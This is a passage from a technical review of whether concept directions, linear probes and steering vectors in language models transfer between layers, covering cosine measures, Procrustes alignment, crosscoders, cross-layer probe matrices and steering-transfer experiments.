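A cosine of 0.5 is therefore compatible with the old signal persisting in full, if the layers in between have added 1.73 times as much in a new direction. Even Henry's mean of 0.285 could arise this way, if the concept's difference vector grew 3.5-fold across a zone. The near-chance values at eight layers are harder to explain this way, because the difference vector would have to become about 80 times as long. In GPT2-XL, the whole stream grows by a factor of only about 1.4 over eight layers. A concept's part of the stream can grow faster than the whole, but hardly by that much, so most of the old component has probably gone.

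If a fraction p of u survives, the formula becomes

cos = p / √(p² + q²)

and the cosine alone can't separate p from q. With p = 1 and q = 1.73 it is 0.5, and with p = 0.2 and q = 0.35 it is also 0.5. These are very different situations for any component at layer 20 that reads along u: in the first it receives the full signal, and in the second a fifth of it.

A researcher can measure p directly by taking the dot product of the unscaled layer-20 difference with u and dividing by the squared length of u. Both Henry and Kocielnik et al. rescale every direction to length 1 before comparing, which discards the lengths needed to calculate p. Even with p = 1, normalisation weakens the signal that the next block receives if the stream has grown in the meantime.

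### Subtraction, replacement and passive copying

The assumption that later layers leave u unchanged is doubtful. The residual stream is a running sum, so Scherbakov and colleagues could split each concept vector exactly into a part from the embedding and a part from each attention and feed-forward block. For 259 concepts in Qwen3-8B, they measured how much each feed-forward block adds along the concept's current direction. The median contribution is negative from block 8 to block 21 and positive from block 22 onwards, so the middle blocks partly erase the signal that reaches them.

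At block 10, the median write along the current direction is −0.098, so the block removes about a tenth of the signal. Ten such blocks would leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if nothing else contributed, but attention also adds to the signal. By layer 18, the total written by attention and the total written by the feed-forward blocks point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72. So p can be close to 1 even though the network has removed much of the original signal and written it again. The blocks that remove the concept signal also shrink, by nearly the same amount, a direction for the situation that both stories in a pair share, so the removal isn't specific to concepts.

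What the direction represents also changes between layers. Scherbakov and colleagues projected 3.3 million story tokens onto each layer's concept vector. The projection's correlation with whether the current word leans towards one side of the contrast fell from 0.36 near the first block to 0.075 at the output. By block 22, its correlation with the preceding words was 0.44. An early direction for honesty may therefore mostly reflect words like "truth", while a later one may reflect whether the passage so far has been about an honest person, so the two directions probably differ.

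A high cosine can mean either that later blocks rewrite the signal or that the skip connection merely copies it. If blocks 11 to 20 write nothing that varies with sentiment, the skip connection carries the layer-10 difference forward unchanged and the cosine is exactly 1, even if no component after layer 10 reads the signal. One way to distinguish copying from rewriting is to remove the direction after layer 10 and look for it again after layer 20. If the signal was only being copied, it should stay absent. If it returns, a later block has written it again from other information in the stream.

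### Angles among concepts

Concepts' directions can change completely from one layer to another while the angles between those directions stay the same. Suppose that after layer 10 a model represents joy as (1, 0, 0, 0) and delight as (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and that after layer 20 it represents them as (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine between each concept's earlier and later directions is 0, but the cosine between joy and delight is 0.6 at both layers.

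Something similar happens with the risk-taking directions that Kocielnik and colleagues studied. At every depth they examined, directions from the same family of methods tend to align, and directions from different families are often nearly perpendicular. The pair of families involved explains 60% of the variation in cosine between methods, while depth explains only 4.5%. Methods in the same family do become more alike over roughly the second quarter of the network, then level off. Because two directions that rotate together keep the same angle between them, the researchers compare methods within each layer and then average the cosines. Averaging each method's vectors over the layers first combines nearly perpendicular vectors from different layers and changes the results by a factor of about eight.

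Two layers can have the same angles between their concept directions without sharing a code, because a shared code requires each concept to have the same direction u at every site. If the concept directions at layer 20 are a rotated copy of those at layer 10, a component that reads joy at layer 10 needs different weights to read it at layer 20.

### Procrustes alignment

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment is the usual test for whether two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation. It finds the rotation that brings one set as close as possible to the other.

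1. Write the concept vectors from the source as the columns of a matrix X, and those from the target as the columns of Y, in the same order.
2. Compute M = Y Xᵀ.
3. Factor M by singular value decomposition into U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and Σ is a diagonal matrix of stretches.
4. Drop the stretches and set R = U Vᵀ. No other orthogonal matrix brings R X closer to Y.
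5. To allow a change of overall size, multiply R by s, the sum of the entries of Σ divided by the sum of the squared entries of X.
6. Apply s · R to concepts that played no part in the fit, and check how close each lands to its own target.

For example, suppose joy goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2) and calm from (0, 1) to (−2, 0). The fitted R is a 90-degree rotation and the scale s is 2. To test the map, we check whether a third concept at (0.6, 0.8) goes to (−1.6, 1.2). If calm had gone to (−1, 0) instead, R would be the same but s would be 1.5, and the map would put both joy and calm in the wrong place because it scales all concepts by the same amount.

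This rigidity makes a successful Procrustes fit more informative than a successful fit with an unrestricted matrix. But rotations are still very flexible in high dimensions. A rotation of GPT2-XL's stream has about 1.3 million free angles, so a good fit on the training concepts alone proves little. Those concepts also don't determine the rotation outside the subspace they span.

### Emotions in Gemma 2

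Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, used this method on 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 2B, 9B and 27B parameters. The vectors come from 205,200 short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, Hollowell subtracted the average over all stories from the average over that emotion's stories, then removed directions that dominate neutral dialogues. Hollowell fitted the Procrustes maps between models, at two-thirds depth in each. To compare layers within a model, Hollowell computed the cosines between all pairs of emotions at each layer and compared these tables across layers, which requires no map.

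The tables stabilize early in the smaller models. Agreement with the table at two-thirds depth reaches 0.97 at layer 7 of 26 in the 2B models and at layer 9 or 10 of 42 in the 9B models, but not until layer 23 of 46 in the 27B models. From the midpoint onwards, the arrangement hardly changes. Among the late layers that Hollowell sampled, the average correlation between tables was 0.992 to 0.993 in five of the six models. The base 27B model averaged 0.949, which rises to 0.994 when its last layer is excluded.

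Indirect evidence suggests that the vectors keep changing direction after the table settles. Hollowell projected each emotion vector onto the output vocabulary and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word among 256,000 tokens. In the base 27B model, the median rank is about 127,700 at the first layer, which is chance level, and about 6,300 at layer 23, where the table settles. It falls below 1,000 at layer 29 and below 100 at layer 34. The projection is the same at every layer and ignores a vector's length, so the improvement after layer 23 must come from a change in direction. The ranks don't show how large that change is. In the 2B and 9B models, the median rank is already within the top few thousand at the first layer.

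Part of the arrangement exists before any layer runs. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the models' token embeddings alone and found that their main axis had a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. At two-thirds depth, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.78. The models may carry the same axis forward and sharpen it, or the deeper axis may be a different one that also follows the ratings. Hollowell says the study doesn't measure which is the case. The obvious next step is to measure the cosine between the two axes, together with p.

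The Procrustes maps between models predict held-out emotion vectors almost perfectly. Hollowell fitted each map on four-fifths of the emotions and predicted the vectors for the rest. Across all fifteen pairs of models, each mapped in one direction, only one predicted vector was closer to another emotion's vector than to the correct one. For the map from the 2B to the 27B base model, the median cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.972.

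Hollowell also gives a strong reason for caution, which is that shared vocabulary could explain these results. When the source and target vectors came from stories on different topics, comparing word counts, with no model and no fitted map, retrieved the right emotion 88% of the time, which Hollowell judges to be as good as the maps. Removing the single-word names of the emotions made no difference. Maps between the embedding tables also placed every held-out emotion correctly. Stories about grief use similar words to stories about sorrow, so any system that keeps track of words will put the two close together. Vocabulary could also explain the stability across depth. Every layer processes the same stories, so two layers could have matching tables because both retain the vocabulary, even if the model does nothing with emotions as such.

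A fitted map is more convincing when it predicts the effects of an intervention. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted rotations between language models of different families on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. Each test steered the receiving model with the rotated vector and recorded how the scores of 2,499 other words shifted. At mid-depth, these shifts had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those from the receiving model's own vector, and shuffling the words removed the effect. An unrestricted map between the models' output vocabularies scored 0.68. At 20–33% of depth, the rotations scored 0.85–0.86 and the vocabulary map scored 0.44–0.48, so word meanings in the output vocabulary explain only part of the match there.

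These maps also connect different models, but a comparison between two layers of one model allows an extra baseline, using no map at all. If held-out emotions from layer 10 match their layer-20 targets without rotation, Procrustes alignment is unnecessary. A match only after rotation means that the layers preserve the arrangement of the emotions but not their directions.

### Feature dictionaries that span layers

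In all of these comparisons, a researcher chooses the concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so it is unclear which feature at layer 20, if any, corresponds to a given feature at layer 10. Three methods from 2024 address this problem with different assumptions about how much layers share features.

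The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, processes several layers together. With h_l for the activation at layer l,

f = ReLU( Σ_l W_l h_l + b )

ĥ_l = V_l f + c_l

All layers share one list of feature strengths f, but each layer has its own matrix V_l, so a feature can have a different direction at every layer. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each feature, equal to its strength times the total length of its vectors across the layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that a typical feature is strongest at one layer and fades on either side, often gradually enough to span much of the network.

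A crosscoder feature that spans two layers shows that two signals occur together, but not that they share a direction, because the training objective doesn't depend on whether the directions agree. If someone rotated all the activations at layer 20, the crosscoder could rotate W_20 and V_20 to match, with the same error and the same penalty. Suppose sentiment has a vector of length 3 at layer 10 and a perpendicular one of length 4 at layer 20, and both always appear together with strength 1. One joint feature incurs a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. Two separate features incur the same penalty but take up two of the crosscoder's limited number of features, so training favours the joint one. To find out whether the signals share a direction, a researcher has to compare the feature's vectors at the two layers. In this example, their cosine is 0.

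In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one standard sparse autoencoder on activations from every layer, which assumes that each feature has the same direction throughout the model. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, though that layer varied from token to token. They had expected features to stay active once they switched on. Because the method builds in a common direction, this result is more informative than persistence would have been. Activity across several layers was more common in larger models, where neighbouring layers' activations are also more alike. The skip connection could also explain this.

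SAE Match, from *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), takes autoencoders trained separately on different layers of Gemma 2 2B and finds the one-to-one pairing of features that makes their weights most similar. Because the autoencoders are trained independently, agreement between them is more meaningful than agreement within a crosscoder, which is trained on several layers jointly. But a one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, including features that first appear at the later layer, so the evidence has to come from the quality of each match rather than the number of pairs.

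Later work relaxed that constraint. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses the cosine between feature vectors to trace where a feature persists, changes or first appears. It compares each feature with the previous layer and with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which helps distinguish a feature that a block has just written from one that the stream has carried along. The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead build in more structure. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones, again with a separate vector for each. This simplifies diagrams of a computation, but by design it merges repeated writes into one feature.

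A crosscoder can also understate how many features layers share. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a base model with its chat version and found that the penalty could shrink a feature's vector in one model to zero even though the feature was present in both. The penalty on vectors at different layers has the same form, so a feature that seems to vanish at layer 20 may only have weakened enough for the penalty to remove its vector there. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid sparse autoencoders for a more basic reason, citing evidence that the learned features often aren't the ones the model uses. This also limits how reliable a pairing of features between layers can be.

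## Reading a concept with a probe made for another layer

A probe trained on activations from layer 10 can run unchanged on activations from layer 20, because the activations at both layers are vectors of the same length in the same coordinates. To test how well this works, a researcher trains a probe at every layer, tests each one on held-out texts at every layer, and arranges the scores in a square table. Let R(s, t) be the score of the probe from layer s on activations from layer t. The diagonal entries, R(t, t), are the ordinary results, where each probe is tested on the layer it was trained on.

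An off-diagonal score means little without the diagonal score for the same test layer. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Suppose the layer-10 probe has an AUROC of 0.80 at layer 20, which is 0.30 above chance. That margin is 94% of the margin for layer 20's own probe if that probe reaches 0.82, but only 63% if it reaches 0.98.

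The table isn't necessarily symmetric. The layer-10 probe may work at layer 20 because the skip connection can carry forward the signal it reads, but the layer-20 probe may fail at layer 10 if it relies on something that layers 11 to 20 add.

### Offset, scale and rotation

Here is the probe from the earlier film-review example, u = (0.8, 0, 0.6) with a threshold of 2.5, applied at a later layer after three kinds of change.

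| Change between the layers | Positive mean | Negative mean | Scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5, 3) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 and 0 | None |
| Add (10, 0, 0) to everything | (14, 5, 3) | (10, 5, 0) | 13 and 8 | New threshold |
| Multiply everything by 3 | (12, 15, 9) | (0, 15, 0) | 15 and 0 | New threshold |
| Quarter turn of the first and third numbers | (−3, 5, 4) | (0, 5, 0) | 0 and 0 | New direction |

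After the offset, both means lie above the threshold, so the probe classifies nearly every review as positive. After the scaling, a negative review's score rises from 1 to 3, and it counts as positive. In both cases the reviews keep their order, and a researcher can correct the threshold without labels by comparing the average and spread of the scores at the two layers. The rotation is worse because the probe gives both means the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

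AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a correlation doesn't change if you add the same number to every prediction or multiply them all by the same positive number. A matrix built from either measure therefore doesn't show whether the probe's scores have the wrong offset or scale. This is useful for studying whether the direction has changed, but it could mislead someone who wants to run a monitor with a fixed threshold at another layer.

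A low cosine between two layers' probes can also be misleading, because the probes may still make almost the same predictions. Suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But each probe's scores have a variance of 100 + 1 = 101, and the covariance between the two sets of scores is 100 − 1 = 99, so their correlation is 99/101, or about 0.98.

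### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is an older way of reading one layer with a decoder made for another. It takes the final normalisation and unembedding, which the model normally applies to the last layer's output, and applies them to the residual stream at an earlier layer to score each token in the vocabulary. It tends to fail at early layers. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which first passes each layer's activations through a fitted affine map (a matrix and an offset). The decoder then reads mapped activations instead of raw ones, so the map may do some of the computation that the remaining layers would have done.

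### Task preferences in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built a full layer-by-layer matrix for Gemma-3-27B. They wanted to read how much the model prefers a task. They showed it two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, including ordinary chat requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and had it choose which to complete. They estimated a utility for each task from these choices, then fitted a linear regression to predict the utility from the residual stream at the token that ends the user's turn.

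The main probe, from layer 32, predicts the utilities of held-out tasks with a correlation of 0.867, or 0.834 when the training data included no tasks on the same topic. A probe on embeddings from a separate text encoder did worse, so the content of the task alone probably doesn't explain the result. The probe also detects some changes in preference. When a prompt told the model to play a cruel villain, the model's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with its default ones, but the default probe's predictions still had a weak positive correlation of 0.243 with the villain's utilities.

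For the matrix, the researchers trained probes at 20 layers. Even at layer 2, a probe's predictions correlated at about 0.6 with held-out utilities. The correlation peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 and declined slowly up to layer 59. The probes' directions fall into two groups, layers 2 to 17 and layers 29 to 59. Within the later group, every pair of probes has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and probes at neighbouring layers have at least 0.8. The early probes are nearly perpendicular to the late ones.

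The predictions show a similar split. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained on any layer predicts utilities from another layer's activations nearly as well as that other layer's own probe does. Probes trained on early layers do poorly on late activations, and vice versa.

This is good evidence that the later half of the network keeps preference information in a form that one linear probe can read. A same-layer baseline helps interpret the cosines in the later group. When Gilg and colleagues refitted the layer-32 probe without one of the five sources of tasks, its cosine with the original was between 0.705 and 0.959. Changing the training tasks can therefore change a probe's direction about as much as moving it several layers.

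The failure between early and late layers is harder to interpret. The early layers do contain relevant information, since the correlation is 0.6 at layer 2. The preference signal may have rotated, or the early probe may rely on something else that happens to predict preferences, such as the topic. A result from layer 32 gives some support to the second explanation. When the researchers removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, it predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, but its performance on new topics collapsed. So one layer can contain several directions that predict the same labels, and probes at different layers may not select corresponding ones.

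### Truth probes that reverse on negated statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that probes at different layers can agree on the training task but measure different things. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes are nearly perfect on held-out sentences of this kind. They then tested each probe, at its own layer, on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". For layers 4 to 10, the AUROC is close to 0, so the probes nearly always rank false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way work on both kinds of sentence.

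A simple explanation is that the early probes read whether the city and the country belong together. That matches the truth in simple statements and is the exact opposite of it in negated ones:

| Statement | True? | City and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

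Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lies along one that stays stable. At layer 7 the shares are about 0.38 and 0.1, respectively. At layer 12 both are about 0.33, and in later layers the stable direction dominates. An earlier study by Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12 and described truth as a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the computation and not a general property of the model.

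The paper compares the directions of probes from different layers, but doesn't test a probe from one layer on another. For simple factual tasks, the cosine similarities between directions change sharply in the middle layers, and late-layer probes resemble each other more than they resemble early ones. For arithmetic, and for counting how many of five or six cities are in a country, the directions converge less and probes can read the truth only at later layers.

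The negated statements are a useful addition to any cross-layer matrix. A layer-7 probe that transferred perfectly to layer 20 on simple statements could still be detecting whether the city and country match, information that layer 20 may well preserve. A fitted map wouldn't solve this, because it could transfer the layer-7 feature accurately and produce a probe that fails on negation at layer 20 too. The texts have to include cases in which the concept and its likely substitutes disagree.

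### Different rules for probes and steering vectors

When two layers differ by more than a rotation, a probe and a steering vector have to change in different ways. Suppose that every activation h at the first layer becomes h′ = Mh at the second, where M is an invertible matrix. Adding v before the map gives M(h + v) = Mh + Mv, so the equivalent steering vector at the second layer is Mv. A probe should instead keep the same score for the same text:

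w′ · h′ = w · h

which requires w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M times w.

If M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and v = w = (1, 1), then the steering vector becomes (2, 0.5) and the probe becomes (0.5, 2). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.47.

If a researcher moves a probe as though it were a steering vector, it can give different scores to two texts that the original probe scored equally. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a score of 4 at the first layer, and they become (6, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). The correct probe, (0.5, 2), still gives 4 for both, but the incorrectly moved probe gives 12.25 and 4.75.

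If M is a rotation, its inverse transpose is M, so the two rules give the same result. If M also stretches all directions by the same amount, the results differ only in length. The choice of rule therefore matters when the layers in between stretch some directions more than others.

The same two rules follow from the usual ways of estimating the vectors. If Δ is the difference between the two classes' means and Σ is the covariance within each class, the difference becomes MΔ and the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. The Fisher discriminant, a standard linear probe, is Σ⁻¹Δ. Computed afresh at the second layer, it is

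(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹MΔ = (M⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

which is exactly the old probe after the probe rule. A difference in means follows the steering rule by construction, but a researcher who uses one as a probe should still move it by the probe rule.

### The best probe and the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the distinction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Within each model they compared a range of directions

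(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes full use of the covariance, and a very large one gives the difference in means. They compared steering effects at equal side effects, measured as the change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences, so a direction couldn't win just by disrupting the model more.

Probing worked best with λ near the average variance per coordinate, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, steering with a direction near the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, though Sadeghi and Becker attribute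 much of this exception to using different texts for probing and steering. Across ten depths, with probing and steering at the same layer, the best steering direction matched the best probe or was closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

A probe gives little weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, even if the concept changes them strongly. Steering has to change those coordinates too if later layers use them. In an extreme case, the difference in means for truthfulness in Gemma has an AUROC of 0.596, barely above chance, but still steers the model.

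Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps on neutral text to move directions between models. These maps have no inverses because the models have different widths, so for the probe rule Sadeghi and Becker fitted a separate map N from the receiving model back to the source. If h_source ≈ N h_target + b, then w · h_source ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_target plus a constant, so Nᵀw is the transferred probe. Fitting a separate reverse map would also be sensible between two layers of one model, because inverting a fitted matrix can greatly amplify small errors.

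Across 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each), transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred differences in means kept 44–93% of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept. The comparison is only approximate because AUROC is compressed near its ceiling. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65–79%, which was more than the differences in means kept in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, and nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

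The choice of rule had a much clearer effect. Probes transferred into Gemma kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUROC with the steering rule, compared with 86–91% with the probe rule. Gemma's truthfulness vector kept 62% of the steering effect in Llama with the steering rule, but had a slightly reversed effect with the probe rule. For reading, a rotation worked about as well as the probe rule in 10 of the 12 cases. These transfers were between models, so they don't measure how much is lost by using the wrong rule between layers.

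### Steering without decoding

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with decoding on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. It used function vectors, computed here as the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without any. Steering counted as successful if it gave more than 10% correct answers, and decoding if the logit lens placed the answer among its ten highest-ranked tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, ten could be steered but not decoded, and three could be decoded but not steered. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the correct capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens never got above 5.6%.

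Nadaf then tried a simplified tuned lens, and 13 of 14 gaps remained (the count differs slightly between the analyses). This lens scales and shifts each coordinate separately, so it can correct scale and offset but can't undo a rotation. Its corrections in Gemma-2 were small, which could mean that the activations are already aligned with the unembedding, as Nadaf suggests, or that they are off by a large rotation, which this lens could do little to correct.

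A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, recovered the answer in five of the ten original cases. Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers as a control, which prevented several false discoveries. For the colours of objects, the real probes ranked the answer in their top ten 82–88% of the time, but the control did at least as well because there are only a few common colours to guess.

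The five remaining cases don't prove that steering works without readable information. The decoders read unsteered runs, in which the model may never have started to work out the answer. At the last layer, the logit lens nearly reproduces the model's next-token prediction, so a low score there partly means that the unsteered model wasn't about to give the answer. The scoring also differed. The decoders had to find the first token of the answer, while steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation.

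When Nadaf applied the logit lens to steered runs, the score for capitals in base Llama still didn't exceed 7.8%. If the last layer was included, that score is hard to reconcile with 88% correct answers, unless the answer often came after the first token or was scored against a different token. But in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the score for object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%.

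### Readable preferences in layers where edits have no effect

A probe can also decode a concept without being able to steer it, as happens in the layers where the preference probes transfer best. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B at 20 layers, adding each layer's own probe direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the other's. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and collapsed above layer 35. They also replaced the activation at the token that ends the user's turn with one from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice more than half the time at each layer from 28 to 34, but almost never at layer 35.

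A single preference probe works up to layer 59, although neither intervention has much effect after layer 35. The skip connection may simply carry the information through the remaining layers after the choice has been made. Even at layer 23, where steering worked best, removing the probe's direction left 98–99% of choices unchanged. Gilg and colleagues think the choice also depends on many other directions, but they note that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to be informative.

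In Qwen-3.5-122B, even the probe from the best layer for reading preferences steered the model only weakly. Its correlation with the model's preferences was 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at the layer where the researchers steered Gemma, but steering along it changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and the model routes each token through a subset of its feed-forward blocks, which may weaken this kind of steering. Even with vectors up to 40 times as large, the change in probability never exceeded 0.17.

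## Writing a concept signal into a different layer

Moving a steering vector to another layer is a harder test of portability than moving a probe, because a steering vector has to change what the rest of the network does with an activation, while a probe only has to detect a pattern in it. Few studies run this test directly. Most steer each layer with a direction computed at that layer, which shows where steering works but changes the vector and the layer together.

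### A controlled transfer

To test whether a sentiment direction from layer 10 of GPT2-XL works after layer 20, a researcher rescales it to keep the same fraction of the stream, then runs the same prompts with four vectors of equal length. These invented results show how much each one changes the gap between the logits of "great" and "terrible":

| Vector added after layer 20 | Change in the gap |
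|---|---|
| Sentiment direction from layer 10 | 2.4 |
| Layer 20's own sentiment direction | 3.0 |
| Formality direction from layer 10 | 0.6 |
| Random vector | 0.1 |

If the layer-10 direction changes the gap by 4.0 at layer 10, its portability is 2.4 / 4.0 = 0.6. But layer 20's own direction changes the gap by only 3.0, so the moved vector is 80% as effective as that direction. The random vector shows that the change isn't caused only by disturbing the stream. The formality direction is a stricter control, because directions from the same layer can share components unrelated to either concept. In this example, up to a quarter of the moved vector's effect may be unrelated to sentiment.

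### Four causes of failure

If the moved vector has little effect, there are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up.

| Cause | What happens at the new layer | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinates | The native direction works, but the moved one fails at any strength | Apply a fitted map to the moved vector |
| Wrong strength | The moved vector fails at the strength tried | Try a range of strengths |
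| No remaining reader | No later block responds to the concept | Freeze the later blocks |
| General disruption | The output changes, but not towards the concept | Compare with a random vector, and check neutral texts |

"Wrong coordinates" is used loosely here, because sites along the residual stream share coordinates. The problem is that the blocks after layer 20 read the concept along a different direction from the one at layer 10.

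Researchers can easily misdiagnose the lack of a later block that reads a moved vector, because a late layer's own direction can work without one. That direction may already contain the result of the computation, which the unembedding converts directly into a higher score for "great". To check for this, researchers can add the direction while holding the outputs of all later blocks at their unsteered values. If the effect stays the same, the direction acts directly on the output scores. The same check applies to a moved vector that succeeds.

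### The carry-forward objection

Moving a vector to an earlier layer is a much easier test to pass, because the vector can reach its original layer even if no block in between uses it. Suppose the direction v comes from layer 20 and is added after layer 10. The skip connection carries it forward, so the stream after layer 20 differs from the unsteered one by v + r, where r is the total change in the outputs of layers 11 to 20. When r is small, the rest of the run is nearly identical to one with v added directly after layer 20.

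We can test for this by adding v after layer 10 and subtracting it after layer 20, at the same token positions. This leaves only r, so any remaining effect must come from layers 11 to 20 responding to v. In the earlier toy model with the stream (c, n, y), the signal (1, 0, 0) had a portability of 1 across layer 1. If we add it before layer 1 and subtract it afterwards, the stream returns to (0, 0, 0) and y stays at 0, so the signal's portability across layer 1 came entirely from the skip connection.

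Differences in stream length also favour writing into earlier layers. The stream lengths given earlier were 100 after layer 10 and 155 after layer 20, so a vector v of length 15.5 taken from layer 20 is a tenth as long as the stream there. Copied unchanged to layer 10, v is 15.5% as long as the stream and still reaches layer 20 at its original length. Layers 11 to 20 therefore get a larger dose than usual, and later layers get the usual one. If v is instead shortened to 10, a tenth of the stream's length at layer 10, it reaches layer 20 at less than two-thirds of its original length.

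### Contrastive Activation Addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues ran an early version of the transfer experiment. They built steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones. For each behaviour, they ran the model on multiple-choice questions twice, once ending with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and once with the letter that matched its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations. To steer the model, they added the vector at every position after the prompt.

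Steering Llama 2 7B Chat at each layer with that layer's own vector had the largest effect around layer 13 of 32. The layer-13 vector also worked when added at other layers. At some earlier layers it had a larger effect than at layer 13 itself, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers concluded that the direction is a general representation of the behaviour and isn't specific to one layer.

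The results at earlier layers only weakly support that conclusion, because the skip connection carries the vector to layer 13 anyway. The larger effects are also unsurprising, because Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, so the vector was probably a larger share of the stream in earlier layers. They acknowledge that the best strength may vary with depth.

The drop at layer 17 is more informative. Weaker relative strength probably doesn't explain it, because if the stream grew by 4.5% per layer, as Heimersheim and Turner measured in GPT2-XL, it would be only 19% longer after four layers. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the information by then, which would mean that no later layer uses it. This would fit with the fact that vectors added at the layer they came from also work best near layer 13. However, the transfer test doesn't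 include a random vector or a vector for another behaviour, and it doesn't compare the layer-13 vector with each later layer's own vector at equal relative strength. Differences between the layers' coordinates could therefore account for part of the drop.

### Patchscopes and back-patching

Two methods from 2024 move whole activations between layers. In Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al.), the researcher chooses the source and target layers separately, and can also change the prompt or the model and apply a map to the activation before inserting it. In a typical use, the researcher copies the activation at a word into a second prompt designed to make the model's continuation describe the copied content. If this fails, the cause could be the new prompt or the new layer.

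Biran and colleagues' back-patching method copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same token position in the same prompt. They tested it on two-step factual questions, such as completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can retrieve Yoko Ono. For many questions the model had answered incorrectly, patching between some pair of layers produced the correct answer. Their explanation is that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse.

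The carry-forward objection is weaker here. If the layers in between only carried the late activation back to its original depth, the run would give the same wrong answer as before, so some block must have responded to the activation in its new layer. But trying many pairs of layers gives the model many chances to produce the correct answer. A good control would make the same number of patches with activations from an unrelated question. A successful back-patch is also weak evidence about any one concept direction, because it moves the whole activation.

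### Facts with one-word answers

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether the logit lens can predict where steering will work. For each layer, Billa calculated a concept's linear accessibility, the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first. Billa also computed a steering vector at each layer, the difference in mean activations between prompts with one chosen answer and prompts with other answers. Billa then added the vector to the activations on the prompts with other answers and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

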